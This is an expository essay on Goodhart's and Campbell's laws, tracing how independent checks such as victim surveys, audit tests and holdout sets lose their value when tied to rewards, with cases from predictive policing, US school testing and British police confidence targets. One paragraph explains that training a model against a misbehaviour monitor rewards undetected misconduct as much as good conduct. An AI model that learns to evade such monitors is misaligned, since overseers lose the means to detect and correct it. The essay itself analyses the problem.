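# How independent checks lose their independence when they become targets

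## What makes a check independent, and how it becomes a target

An independent check is a second measurement of the same thing, with errors that do not depend on what the measured system does. Statisticians compare police records with a survey of crime victims. Education researchers compare the exam that decides a school's funding with an exam that has no consequences, and machine-learning developers compare a model's training score with its score on a holdout set (test items that they keep out of training). The second number is useful because nobody has been optimizing for it. Once a reward, a penalty or a training signal depends on it, people and systems start to optimize for it, and the two numbers can still agree after both have become inaccurate. Social scientists have discussed this effect since the 1970s, mostly under the names Goodhart's law and Campbell's law.

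### Patrols and records

A police department might send patrols wherever its records show the most crime. Officers log the offences they find, so recorded crime rises in the districts they patrol, and the department sends more patrols there the next week. Districts without patrols add little to the records. After a few months, the maps of recorded crime and patrols look alike, which seems to confirm that the department sent its officers to the right places.

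*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves how far this can go in a simple model. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn starts with red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the incidents on file. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, goes to the matching district and, if she finds a crime there, adds another ball of the same colour. When the two districts have the same crime rate, A's long-run share of the urn is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. That share depends only on the old records and chance, and no amount of further patrolling reveals that the districts are identical. When a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B an 11% chance, the share of patrols that go to B tends to 100%, whereas patrolling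 in proportion to crime would send the officer there about 52% of the time. Both results hold even though the officer is unprejudiced and records exactly what she finds.

Residents phone the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby, so their calls aren't part of the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues show that such reports weaken the runaway effect but don't remove it. With the 10% and 11% put in, their formula gives B about 62% of the patrols if patrol discoveries carry nine-tenths of the weight in the data and residents' reports one-tenth.

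A household survey of victims is further removed. Interviewers ask a sample of residents which crimes they have suffered, including those they never told the police about, and last month's patrol routes have no bearing on whose door the interviewers knock on. If the files show nearly all the crime in B and the survey shows B only slightly ahead, the comparison exposes the loop. (A victim survey has little to offer on drug offences, which usually leave no victim to interview. Lum and Isaac, whose simulation of the PredPol software in Oakland Ensign and colleagues built on, used public-health data on drug use instead, and found that the software's predictions drifted far from the underlying rate.)

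The police files here are the *main measure*, the number people normally use to run, manage or train a system. The survey is the independent check. The cycle from files to patrols and back is an *optimization loop*, in which a measured result changes what the system does next. A measure becomes a *target* when someone attaches a reward, penalty or training signal to it. Its *stakes* are a result's consequences for those who can influence it. The survey has no stakes for the police, but a government can create them by making the survey figure a police target, as happened in Britain.

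### What "independent" can mean

Independence can mean several things, which people tend to confuse. *Statistical* independence means that the errors of the two measurements are unrelated, so knowing that the burglary count in police files is too high in some district doesn't help predict whether the survey figure is too high there. *Causal* independence means that the measured party can change the result only by changing the thing being measured. Police who prevent burglaries will lower the survey figure, as they should. *Organisational* independence means that the people who measure do not answer to the people they measure.

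Statistical independence can exist without any other kind. A police department's own research office might run a victim survey in a year when nobody's budget or promotion depends on the answers. The chief could edit the tables but has no reason to. The psychologist Donald Campbell described a real case close to this in a 1976 paper, reprinted in 2011. In Chicago, the vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had very few, yet people there distrusted the vote count and widely trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made no use of the census figures.

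A check can have causal independence without any other kind. A factory might own a sealed smoke meter that sends its readings straight to a regulator. The meter is causally independent because nobody can alter a reading, but it is not organisationally independent, because the factory pays for it and for the staff who look after it. If hot weather makes both the meter and the factory's other instruments read low, they will all agree and all be wrong.

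Organisational independence is the easiest kind to see from outside, and probably the easiest to overrate. Even when a publisher with no ties to a school writes, prints and marks a test for it, a teacher who has got hold of the questions can drill her pupils in the answers. If the school's own exam uses similar questions, the drilling raises scores on both.

The statistical property makes a comparison informative, and the other two matter because they protect it. An auditor with a different employer is harder to pressure, and someone who wants to influence a result can't do so without access to it.

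### Why agreement can stop being evidence

Suppose police files and a survey are each wrong one time in five about whether crime fell last year. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong one time in twenty-five, so their agreement is good evidence. If the same cause spoils both, they will be wrong together one time in five, and the second measurement adds nothing to the first.

The same point holds for quantities. Write the main measure as the true value plus an error $e$, and the check as the true value plus an error $u$. The gap between the two measurements is $e - u$; the true value has dropped out. The variance of that gap is

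$$\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_u^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_e\sigma_u,$$

where $\sigma_e$ and $\sigma_u$ are the typical sizes of the errors and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With $\rho = 0$, the gap stays small only if both errors are small, and a close match is then good news about both measurements. As $\rho$ approaches 1, with errors of similar size, the gap shrinks towards zero however large the errors are. Stakes can push $\rho$ upwards. A department that gains from a low figure in its files and also from a low figure in the survey has a motive to work on both, and whatever it does ends up in $e$ and $u$ alike.

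Disagreement between a check and the measure it checks can also mislead. In schools the usual check is an *audit test*, a low-stakes test that researchers use to judge whether gains on a high-stakes test are real or reflect *score inflation*, a rise in scores larger than the improvement in what pupils know. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) lists ways in which this comparison can mislead even when no teacher has coached pupils for the audit test. Pupils who know that a test has no consequences may not try very hard. The two tests may exclude different pupils, and where only a sample of schools sits the audit test, the sample may change over time. Low motivation distorts comparisons of trends less than comparisons of scores in a single year, because a constant shortfall in effort cancels out of a trend, but a growing shortfall will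 look like score inflation.

### Observing, selecting, rewarding

How quickly a check loses its independence depends on what people do with its results. The mildest use is observation, where someone reads the result and the party it describes faces no consequences. The American National Assessment of Educational Progress has served as an audit test largely because it is used this way. Koretz and Béguin note that it is a broad measure and that schools rarely prepare pupils for it.

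*Selecting with a check*, which means using it to accept or discard finished candidates without adjusting any of them to pass, puts more pressure on it. For example, a developer might train ten models, run each one on the holdout set and release the one with the best score. None of the models learned from the holdout set, but choosing the best score favors models that did well by luck. The winner's score will therefore tend to be somewhat too high, by an amount that depends on the number of candidates and the noise in the test.

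The heaviest use of a check is to reward people for its result or to train a system on it. *Training on a check* means adjusting a system so that it scores better. Exploiting a flaw in the check now raises the score, and optimization keeps reinforcing the exploits that raise it most. For example, a *monitor* is a program that reads a model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity and flags misbehaviour. If a developer penalises a model each time the monitor flags it, training rewards good conduct and undetected misconduct equally, because neither is penalised. Paying a teacher according to her pupils' test gains creates the same kind of incentive.

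People can also move up this scale without noticing. In machine learning this usually happens through *contamination*, when test items, or close copies of them, end up in the training data. The developer thinks she is observing how the model performs on new questions, but she has already trained it on them.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks began targeting the quantity of money to control inflation. Each country chose, from several definitions of "money", the one whose past relationship with national income looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Oil prices and a property boom and bust could account for some of this, but Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the quantities that central banks had chosen as targets. In *Problems of monetary management*, a paper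 for a conference in Sydney, Goodhart (1975) stated as a law that a pattern economists have found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". One reason, which McIntyre (2000) takes from the 1990–91 edition of *Pears Cyclopaedia*, is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. A bank facing a limit on one kind of deposit offers its customers something similar that falls outside the official definition.

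In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart later called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He added that authorities that set a target want to show they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or look away while the people they regulate manipulate the figures. Pressure on a check can therefore come from the people who commissioned it.

Campbell approached the problem through the evaluation of social programmes. He presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, Dartmouth College issued it as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), and a journal version followed in 1979. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says he arguably came first, and these dates support that. He stated two laws in one sentence: the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure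 to falsify it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Campbell's main police example is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a department solves. Drawing on fieldwork by Jerome Skolnick, he described departments under pressure that failed to record complaints, or put off recording them until they had solved the case. He observed that outsiders could hardly detect this because no independent record of the complaints existed. Plea bargaining also inflated the rate, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. The pressure to raise the clearance rate was therefore also affecting the sentences that courts handed down.

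The school example comes from Texarkana, Arkansas. According to Education Week (2010), a federal programme there set out in 1969 to raise the reading and mathematics scores of some 300 pupils, and the money had to be returned for any pupil who did not reach a set level. According to Campbell, the contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. An outside evaluator uncovered the practice. The contractors argued in their defence that the contract defined the goal as better scores on that one test. Campbell still thought achievement tests a fair indicator where teachers teach normally and aim at general competence.

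One of Campbell's cases is a check that became a target. Early American estimates of enemy casualties in Vietnam were impossible to verify and unbelievably large, so officials introduced the "body count", which was meant to be cautious and verifiable and included only enemy dead left on the battlefield. Then commanders began to grade battalions by it, and units acquired a new goal, "that of having bodies to count". Campbell connected this pressure to the massacre at My Lai.

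The most familiar wording came two decades later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audit in British universities. "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," she wrote in 1997. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* traces the sentence to page 308 of her article, and McIntyre notes that she was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. In her own example, this happens without any cheating. The more a university expects every student to get an upper-second-class degree, the less anyone can learn from that degree about a particular student.

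The three statements describe different failures, though people often treat them as interchangeable. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities. A central bank could measure its chosen form of money perfectly and still find that the measure no longer predicted inflation. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the original relationship was real and that it depended on the institutions of the period. Campbell's is about an indicator that people falsify or game, and the damage to the activity behind it. Strathern's covers both kinds of failure and names no mechanism, which helps explain why it has spread so widely. It is also all-or-nothing, whereas Campbell's "the more" allows for degrees and so better fits the difference between observing a number and paying people for it.

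All of this evidence is thin. Campbell described his own as "predominantly anecdotal", and neither he nor Goodhart estimated how large the distortion usually is. Evidence of distortion also doesn't establish whether a target was a mistake. Koretz and Béguin, who found that Campbell's law applied in American schools, accept that an accountability system can do a lot of good on balance even with some corruption in its scores.

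Campbell's second law describes harm that an independent check cannot undo. A clean second test in Texarkana would have shown that the scores were false, but it would not have restored the lesson time pupils spent memorising answers. Campbell also expected the checks themselves to be corrupted. He predicted that once governments used opinion surveys to judge local services, political organisations would campaign to get residents to answer in particular ways, some people would attempt the equivalent of stuffing ballot boxes, and respondents would learn to exaggerate their complaints. He thought surveys would remain useful if researchers could develop safeguards, and urged them to start before the problem arrived.

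## How pressure separates a score from what it measures

The Texarkana contractors taught pupils the answers to particular questions, but scores can also be inflated without anyone cheating. A test covers only part of a subject. If a teacher's pay or a school's reputation depends on the result, even an honest teacher has a reason to spend more time on the tested part. *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) models how this happens.

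### Test weights and inference weights

The model's basic unit is the *performance element*, a deliberately vague term for anything a pupil can do well or badly that affects either her score or the conclusions people draw from it. Adding fractions is one element, and ruling out wrong options in a multiple-choice question is another. If $\pi_i$ is performance on element $i$ and $\zeta$ is the score, then

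$$\zeta = f(\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial \pi_i}.$$

The partial derivative $\lambda_i$ is the element's *test weight*. It measures how much the score changes when performance on that element improves slightly and everything else stays the same. The function $f$ can take any form.

Each element also has an *inference weight*, its importance to the conclusion people want to draw. If parents read a score as "how well pupils here know mathematics", geometry has a large inference weight whether or not the exam tests it. Koretz and Béguin concede that people specify these weights vaguely and that no simple formula defines them.

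The two sets of weights never match exactly. One state exam gave coordinate geometry far more weight than the state's standards justified, because the algebra questions kept relying on it. Many elements that matter never appear on the test, even if it covers every line of the curriculum, because each topic can take many forms and the exam uses only one or two. Other elements affect the score but don't matter. For example, a test writer may always draw straight-line graphs that slope upwards and cross the vertical axis above zero, although that kind of line has no special importance.

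When stakes are low, these mismatches do little harm. Pupils who are good at the tested material are usually good at the rest, so a sample can stand for the whole. In Education Week in 2008, Koretz compared a test to a political poll, which also relies on a sample. To extend the comparison, a candidate who knew which thousand voters the pollster would phone could campaign to those voters alone. Koretz added that aligning a test well with the curriculum doesn't solve the problem. Even if every question deserves its place, scores will still inflate if teachers neglect important material that the test leaves out.

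### An example with four topics

Suppose mathematics consists of arithmetic, algebra, geometry and statistics, all equally important, so each has an inference weight of 0.25. The state exam covers only arithmetic and algebra, each with a test weight of 0.5. Under pressure to raise scores, teachers shift lesson time towards those two topics. Pupils improve by 10 points in each tested topic and lose 4 points in each of the others.

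The exam score rises by $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 10 = 10$. The true average rises by $(10 + 10 - 4 - 4)/4 = 3$. Seven of the ten points are inflation. When the score and the true average are both weighted sums, with $w_i$ as the inference weights, the inflation is

$$\sum_i (\lambda_i - w_i)\,\Delta\pi_i.$$

Arithmetic and algebra contribute 2.5 points each to this sum, because the exam counts their gains twice as heavily as it should. Geometry and statistics contribute 1 point each, because the exam leaves out their losses. Even if pupils had lost nothing in the untested topics, the score would have overstated their progress by 5 points. If all four topics had improved equally, the score would not have been inflated, however unevenly the exam weighted them.

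An audit test that covers all four topics equally would rise by 3 points, and the gap of 7 would expose the inflation. But if the state starts paying bonuses for the audit test too, teachers might buy practice books for it, and familiarity with its question styles might add 7 points without improving anyone's mathematics. Both tests would then show a gain of 10, and there would be no gap to expose the inflation.

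Real audit tests also have mismatched weights. Scores would rise by 5.3 points on an audit that covered arithmetic, algebra and geometry equally, hiding part of the inflation, but by only 0.7 points on one that covered arithmetic, geometry and statistics, exaggerating the inflation.

### Reallocation, coaching, exclusion and cheating

The four-topic example is a case of *reallocation*, which means shifting lesson time and other resources towards the material a test covers. The result for each tested topic is still accurate, since the pupils have learned more algebra. The error is to read the total as a measure of mathematics as a whole. Reallocation doesn't inflate scores if the neglected material was unimportant, and one aim of a testing programme may be to get teachers to drop such material.

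*Coaching* means focusing on details of a test that don't matter to the conclusion drawn from the score. Koretz and Béguin quote a preparation book for the tenth-grade exam in Massachusetts. The exam's questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually have whole-number answers, so the book advises pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who does this may get the question right without being able to use the theorem. Coaching therefore makes even the score for a single topic misleading. Marking schemes can have a similar effect on essays and open questions. One teacher told researchers that only "what's in the rubrics gets done".

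Writing a new exam every year doesn't necessarily prevent coaching, because the new questions often closely resemble the old ones. Sometimes the resemblance is deliberate, since similar questions make it easier to compare one year's scores with the next. The Educational Testing Service, a large American test publisher, has worked on templates for producing nearly interchangeable versions of a question.

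A school can also raise its average by changing who is tested. If nine pupils score 60 and one scores 20, the average is 56, but it rises to 60 if the tenth pupil stays home. An audit test detects this only if it includes the pupils the school left out. If a state makes weak third-graders repeat the year, its fourth-grade average will probably rise on every test, including the audit, so an audit can miss this related practice altogether.

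Audit tests can also have exclusion problems. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the usual American audit test, rose between 1994 and 1998, and a dispute followed over the pupils with disabilities who had not taken it. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher checked the gains by comparing the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's own high-stakes test, and concluded that the gains were as large as first reported.

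*Cheating* covers leaked questions, altered answer sheets and help during the exam. It raises scores without changing what pupils know, and an audit test run by outsiders should expose it.

### Multitask incentives and the variants of Goodhart's law

Economists have studied the same problem from the employer's side. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) consider a worker whose employer can measure some parts of her job and not others. Paying for the measured part draws effort away from the rest whenever the two compete for her time. Let $B_1$ be the value to the employer of a little more measured work, $B_2$ the value of a little more unmeasured work, and $s$ the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. If the employer can't measure the second task at all, the best bonus rate is proportional to

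$$B_1 - s B_2.$$

In the four-topic example, pupils lost 4 points in each untested topic for every 10 gained in each tested one, so $s = 0.4$. If all topics are equally valuable, the expression equals $0.6\,B_1$, so some bonus is still worthwhile, but a smaller one than if pupils had lost nothing in the untested topics. If the untested topics were two and a half times as valuable as the tested ones, the best bonus would be zero.

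Holmström and Milgrom used teachers as an example. They thought opponents of test-based pay could be right to prefer a fixed salary, because bonuses for test scores might lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things that exams measure badly. This argument depends on teachers working reasonably hard without a bonus. In the model, random error in the measure and the worker's dislike of risk are further reasons for a smaller bonus. Removing the random error would not remove the $s B_2$ term, so a more precise exam can still distort teaching.

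Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, each a way a measure can fail under pressure. The *regressional* variant is the effect of luck, which inflates the result of the school with the largest one-year gain just as it inflates that of the best of ten models. In the *extremal* variant, a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down when someone pushes the measure far outside them. Algebra and geometry scores are correlated in most schools, but may not be in a school that has stopped teaching geometry. The *causal* variant occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when pupils memorise Pythagorean ratios. In the *adversarial* variant, people exploit the measure for their own aims, as when a head teacher arranges for weak pupils to be absent.

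Real cases often combine several of these variants. Coaching, for example, works through the causal variant but usually has an adversarial motive. Unlike the others, the regressional variant occurs even if nobody responds to the incentive, so honest staff and secret questions do nothing to prevent it.

### Kentucky and Texas

Kentucky began testing pupils under the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS) in the early 1990s, with rewards and sanctions for schools. Koretz and Barron examined the resulting gains in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). *Gauging Growth* (2007), by Fuller, Wright and colleagues, reports Koretz and Barron's finding that fourth-grade KIRIS reading scores rose by three-quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, while fourth-grade NAEP scores did not change. For comparison,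 the gap between white and Black pupils on large American tests has ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations.

Fuller and colleagues argue that teaching to the test can't fully explain this, because Kentucky changed its test forms each year. They suspect that low pass marks played a larger part. Neither point is very persuasive. New forms can repeat old question styles, and a low pass mark would explain why many pupils passed but not why the average rose so fast. Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

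In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), to graduate from high school, and the results affected the evaluations and sometimes the pay of teachers and principals. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared fourth-graders in 1994 with fourth-graders in 1998 on both TAAS and NAEP. White pupils' reading scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP. For Black pupils, Fuller and colleagues give figures of 0.49 and 0.14. Mathematics gains are harder to compare because the two tests covered different four-year periods. Texas fourth-graders made substantial mathematics gains on NAEP, larger than the national gains, but their TAAS gains were larger still.

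The tests also showed opposite trends in the racial gap. On NAEP, the gap between white and Black fourth-graders in reading was about one standard deviation in 1998, slightly larger than in 1994. On TAAS, it had shrunk to about half that size. Part of the difference may come from a ceiling on TAAS scores, because the strongest pupils couldn't improve much if they were already getting nearly everything right.

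Klein and colleagues also had data from 20 schools in one part of Texas, where about 2,000 fifth-graders took TAAS in spring 1997 and three other tests a few weeks later. Among individual pupils, TAAS mathematics scores had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on a separate open-ended mathematics test, but among school averages the correlation was only 0.02. School averages on TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading had a correlation of 0.85. In these schools, average TAAS mathematics scores were almost no help in predicting which schools would do well on another mathematics test. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the 20 schools weren't chosen to be representative, so the results can't support a conclusion about Texas as a whole.

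Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* criticises the study for ignoring differences in pupils' backgrounds and for relying on a small amount of imperfect data. An earlier RAND study that did adjust for background had rated Texas highly on NAEP. Ignoring background weakens the comparison between Texas and the rest of the country, but it matters less for the comparison between two tests within Texas, since a change in the state's population should affect scores on both. Klein and colleagues write that they don't know why the two tests diverged, and offer narrow test preparation as one plausible explanation.

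### The gap across all states since 2009

Kentucky and Texas drew attention because their gains were so large, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. The broadest estimate comes from *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), which compares two-year changes on state tests with changes on NAEP in reading and mathematics, in grades 4 and 8, for the 50 states and Washington DC. It excludes the pandemic years from 2019 to 2022 and any comparison in which a state had changed its test or its pass marks, which leaves 628 pairs of trends between 2009 and 2024.

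State scores rose by an average of 0.060 standard deviations every two years and NAEP scores by 0.014, so about three-quarters of the average state gain did not appear on NAEP. The gap was 0.045 over the whole period and 0.049 since 2015. There was no gap in 2011–13, and it was largest, at 0.085, in 2013–15, when only 26 pairs were usable.

| Tests and period | State gain minus NAEP gain, in standard deviations per two years | Source |
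|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 reading, 1992–94 | 0.75 | Fuller and colleagues |
| Texas, grade 4 reading, 1994–98, Black pupils | 0.18 | Fuller and colleagues |
| Texas, grade 4 reading, 1994–98, white pupils | 0.09 | Klein and colleagues |
| 4 states, 1990s | 0.08 | reardon and colleagues, citing Jacob (2007) |
| 26 states, 2003–05 | 0.08 | reardon and colleagues, citing Ho (2007) |
| All states with stable tests, 2009–24 | 0.045 | reardon and colleagues |

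(The Texas figures are half the four-year gaps.)

A gap of 0.05 is small, but if it lasted for ten years on an unchanged test, it would add up to 0.25 standard deviations, about the benefit that Klein and colleagues cite for small classes in Tennessee.

NAEP is also a noisy check. It typically tests about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools for each combination of state, subject and grade, while states test nearly everyone. The reliability of NAEP's two-year trends, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between states, is only 0.49, and 0.38 since 2015. The typical error in a single NAEP trend is 0.044 standard deviations, about as large as the average gap. An official will usually learn very little about inflation by comparing one state's two trends over two years, unless they differ as much as Kentucky's did. Averaging over hundreds of pairs of trends makes the smaller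 gap visible.

State trends are biased upwards but still contain information about NAEP trends. Reardon and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.61 between true state and NAEP trends since 2015, which could be as high as 0.87 if states introduce large errors when they link one year's scale to the next. If an analyst subtracts the average bias and then pulls each state's trend strongly towards the NAEP average, the typical error falls to 0.032, lower than NAEP's own. Using both tests lowers it to 0.026. Goodhart's warning applies to this correction too, because it relies on a relationship that the researchers estimated from past NAEP results, and new pressure on the state tests could change that relationship.

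The study treats the average gap as descriptive, and it is not a clean estimate of inflation. Teachers are supposed to teach the state's curriculum, which state tests follow more closely than NAEP does, so pupils may have made real progress on material that NAEP gives little weight. Such progress could plausibly account for much of a gap of 0.05. It is a poor explanation for Kentucky, where pupils would have had to become much better at the state's version of reading without improving at all on NAEP's. Researchers could better distinguish real progress from inflation if they knew what teachers had changed. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ responses to high-stakes testing and the validity of gains*, piloted several kinds of survey question to find this out. The most promising showed teachers actual items from the high-stakes test and from other tests.

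### Do pupils simply not try on the audit test?

Klein and colleagues expect any lack of effort on NAEP to be fairly constant from year to year, in which case it would not distort the trends. Falling effort also seems unlikely to explain the divergence for Black fourth-graders in Texas, because it would have had to hide about 0.35 standard deviations of real progress within four years, while NAEP reading scores in the state kept rising roughly in line with the nation's.

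Low effort on NAEP is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the smaller national gap. Since 2015, average state scores have risen by 0.041 standard deviations every two years, while NAEP scores have fallen by 0.008. A slow decline in effort on NAEP could produce that pattern, and we can't rule it out from the scores alone. Low effort could also explain part of the result from the 20 Texas schools. The three additional tests agreed well with one another, but none had consequences for the pupils, and differences between schools in how hard pupils tried would have affected all three.

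### Stakes or lax security?

Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that test scores inflate because of lax security, whatever the stakes, and that researchers have blamed the wrong cause. His evidence comes from John Cannell, a West Virginia physician who discovered in 1987 that every state was reporting elementary school test results above the national average. Districts had bought the tests from commercial publishers and run them themselves. Administrators could read the questions in advance, use the same form year after year and even mark the answers. Phelps points out that all but one of the tests carried no formal consequences for pupils, teachers or schools.

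Phelps measured inflation as the number of points by which a state's average exceeded the 50th percentile, minus the state's advantage on NAEP. Inflation was 11.4 points in states with a high-stakes test and 8.2 in states without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was 10.6 points in states with lax security, 9.7 in those with moderate security, and 8.9 in those with tight security.

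These figures don't support his conclusion very well. The difference between lax and tight security is 1.7 points, about half the difference he dismisses for stakes, and it is based on 23 states. The comparison of stakes is also indirect. He checked whether states with a high-stakes exam had more inflation on other tests, nearly all of them without formal stakes. Even if stakes inflate scores on the test they are attached to, there is no strong reason to expect them to inflate scores on other tests.

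The dispute is partly about what counts as stakes. Phelps counts only consequences set by law or regulation. But a superintendent who wants good headlines or a better job also gains from a high score, and in Cannell's cases he could often influence that score. If such gains count as stakes, both explanations can be correct, because the stakes gave superintendents a motive to raise scores and poor security made it easy to do so.

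Phelps also cites research on commercial coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. A review of 21 published comparisons estimated that coaching raised scores by 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal section and 0.16 on mathematics, effects he calls "virtually nothing". But both are larger than the average gap between state tests and NAEP over two years. The courses were also short, whereas a schoolteacher can prepare a class for months, so these results don't rule out coaching as a cause of that gap.

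Phelps's argument about security is strongest for cheating. Texas teachers gave TAAS to their own pupils, and Klein and colleagues note documented cases of cheating in the state. But Texas also published its questions after each exam and wrote similar ones for the next, so teachers could coach their classes from old papers without breaking any rule. None of these studies measured how much of the inflation came from cheating and how much from coaching.

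## Crime surveys adopted as police targets

Kentucky and Texas attached stakes to their own tests rather than to NAEP, but British governments attached them to the independent check itself. By 2002 they were using the British Crime Survey, the outside check on police records, to judge the police. For almost sixteen months in 2009 and 2010, the only national numerical target for the police in England and Wales was based on one question in the survey.

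### From police records to the survey

The survey dates from the early 1980s. It uses a random sample of households and covers the year before each interview. Trained coders decide which answers describe crimes and classify them. The UK Statistics Authority's *Overcoming Barriers to Trust in Crime Statistics* (2010) treats it as a better guide than police records to trends in common crimes against individuals and households, though it leaves out businesses and people who live in institutions. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, paid for the survey, and a commercial company did the interviews.

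In an early use of the survey to judge the police, the Home Office measured their contribution to reducing anti-social behaviour by "feelings of public safety", a survey result broken down by police force area. A minister explained the measure to Parliament (Hansard, 2002).

The Home Office had measured progress on its targets for reducing burglary and vehicle crime by the crimes that the police recorded. For the targets covering 2003–04 to 2005–06, it switched to the survey. According to Hansard (2003), ministers made the decision while setting those targets and announced it in a written statement on 25 March 2003. When a member of Parliament asked whom they had consulted, the reply named nobody.

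The reply gave no reason for the switch either, but police records were a poor basis for a target. Police forces had long kept some reported crimes out of their returns, which officers called "cuffing", after the magician's trick of making things disappear up a sleeve. *Written Evidence from Dr Rodger Patrick* (2013), a submission to Parliament by a researcher who wrote his doctorate on police gaming, says that victims used to have to convince an officer that a crime had happened. In April 2002 a new national standard required officers to record a crime if it had probably happened and no credible evidence contradicted the victim. Following the standard would raise recorded crime even if actual crime stayed the same, so a target based on police records would have penalised the forces that followed it best. Officers also could not keep a burglary out of the survey figures if a householder described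 it to an interviewer.

In 2004 several survey results became statutory police indicators: the share of people who thought their local police did a good job, the risk of personal and household crime, fear of crime, and feelings of safety. The list also kept burglary, robbery and vehicle crime rates from police records, so forces still had a stake in what their own records showed.

### The confidence target

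In March 2009 the Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, announced that she had scrapped every central police target but one. The Home Office's *Home Secretary challenges police to be answerable to the public* (2009) gives a national baseline of 45% for the remaining target, which was to reach 55% by March 2011 and 60% by March 2012. Each force also had its own baseline and targets. Every force had to gain at least 12 percentage points, and those with the lowest scores generally had to gain more. Cleveland, the highest scorer, had to go from 54% to 66%, while South Wales had to go from 38.7% to 59.2%.

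*Exploring public confidence in the police and local councils* (Charlton and Morton, 2011) gives the exact question. It began with a statement that the police and the local council were jointly responsible for dealing with anti-social behaviour and crime in the respondent's area. Respondents then said how far they agreed that the two were dealing with the issues "that matter in this area". The score was the percentage who answered "strongly agree" or "tend to agree".

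The confidence target differed from the burglary target. The survey's burglary count had been an independent check on police figures for two decades before it became a target. The confidence question entered the survey only in October 2007, and Rix, Joshua and colleagues (2009), in *Improving public confidence in the police*, date the government commitment that it measured to April 2008. The question therefore had almost no history before it was used for a target, and police files contained nothing to compare it with. The survey was the main measure of confidence, and the Home Office had no equally established check on it.

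The score rose from 46% in the year to September 2008 to 49% in the year to March 2009 and 50% in the year to September 2009. Nearly all the interviews behind the rise to 49% took place before forces received their individual targets, but forces had known since July 2008 that the government was proposing a single confidence target. We can't tell from these figures how much the target contributed.

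The target did not last long enough to settle the matter, because the new Home Secretary, Theresa May, abolished it with immediate effect after the 2010 election. Russell (2010) reports in *May ditches police pledges* that she told police leaders on 29 June that "targets hinder the fight against crime" and that their mission was to cut crime. In Russell's account, she objected to targets in general and did not accuse anyone of manipulating the survey.

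### What a police force could do about its score

Reducing crime was almost the only way to improve survey results for burglary and vehicle crime, because victims described their own losses to interviewers who did not work for the police. Public confidence responded less to falls in crime. Rix and colleagues note that recorded crime had fallen considerably over ten years while the public still believed it was rising.

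Forces could also improve their service, but this raised confidence slowly and unevenly. *Public confidence in the police*, an analysis of the survey's own data, found that people who were dissatisfied with how the police had handled a matter were always less likely to express confidence. A satisfactory encounter would maintain confidence and might improve it. Most people have no encounter with the police in a given year, so even a force that treated everyone it met extremely well would have directly reached only a minority of respondents.

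Publicity could reach the rest. *Influencing trust and confidence in the London Metropolitan Police* (Hohl, Bradford and Stanko, 2010) reports a test of this for the London force, in which 2,836 residents of seven electoral wards were interviewed between 1 May and 31 July 2008. On 10 June, every household in three of the wards received a newsletter, 17,117 copies in all. It described what residents had said they were worried about, what local officers had done about it and how well that had worked. The other four wards received nothing. Because interview dates were random, the people interviewed before and after 10 June should have been similar.

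One question, taken from the British Crime Survey, was how good a job the local police were doing. The average answer on its five-point scale rose from 3.126 to 3.294 in the newsletter wards. In the other wards it fell from 3.412 to 3.353, a change small enough to be chance. The net gain of about 0.23 is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. A separate score for how well the police engaged with the community also rose. One of its four components was a question on whether the police were dealing with things that matter to local people, which is very close to the wording of the later target.

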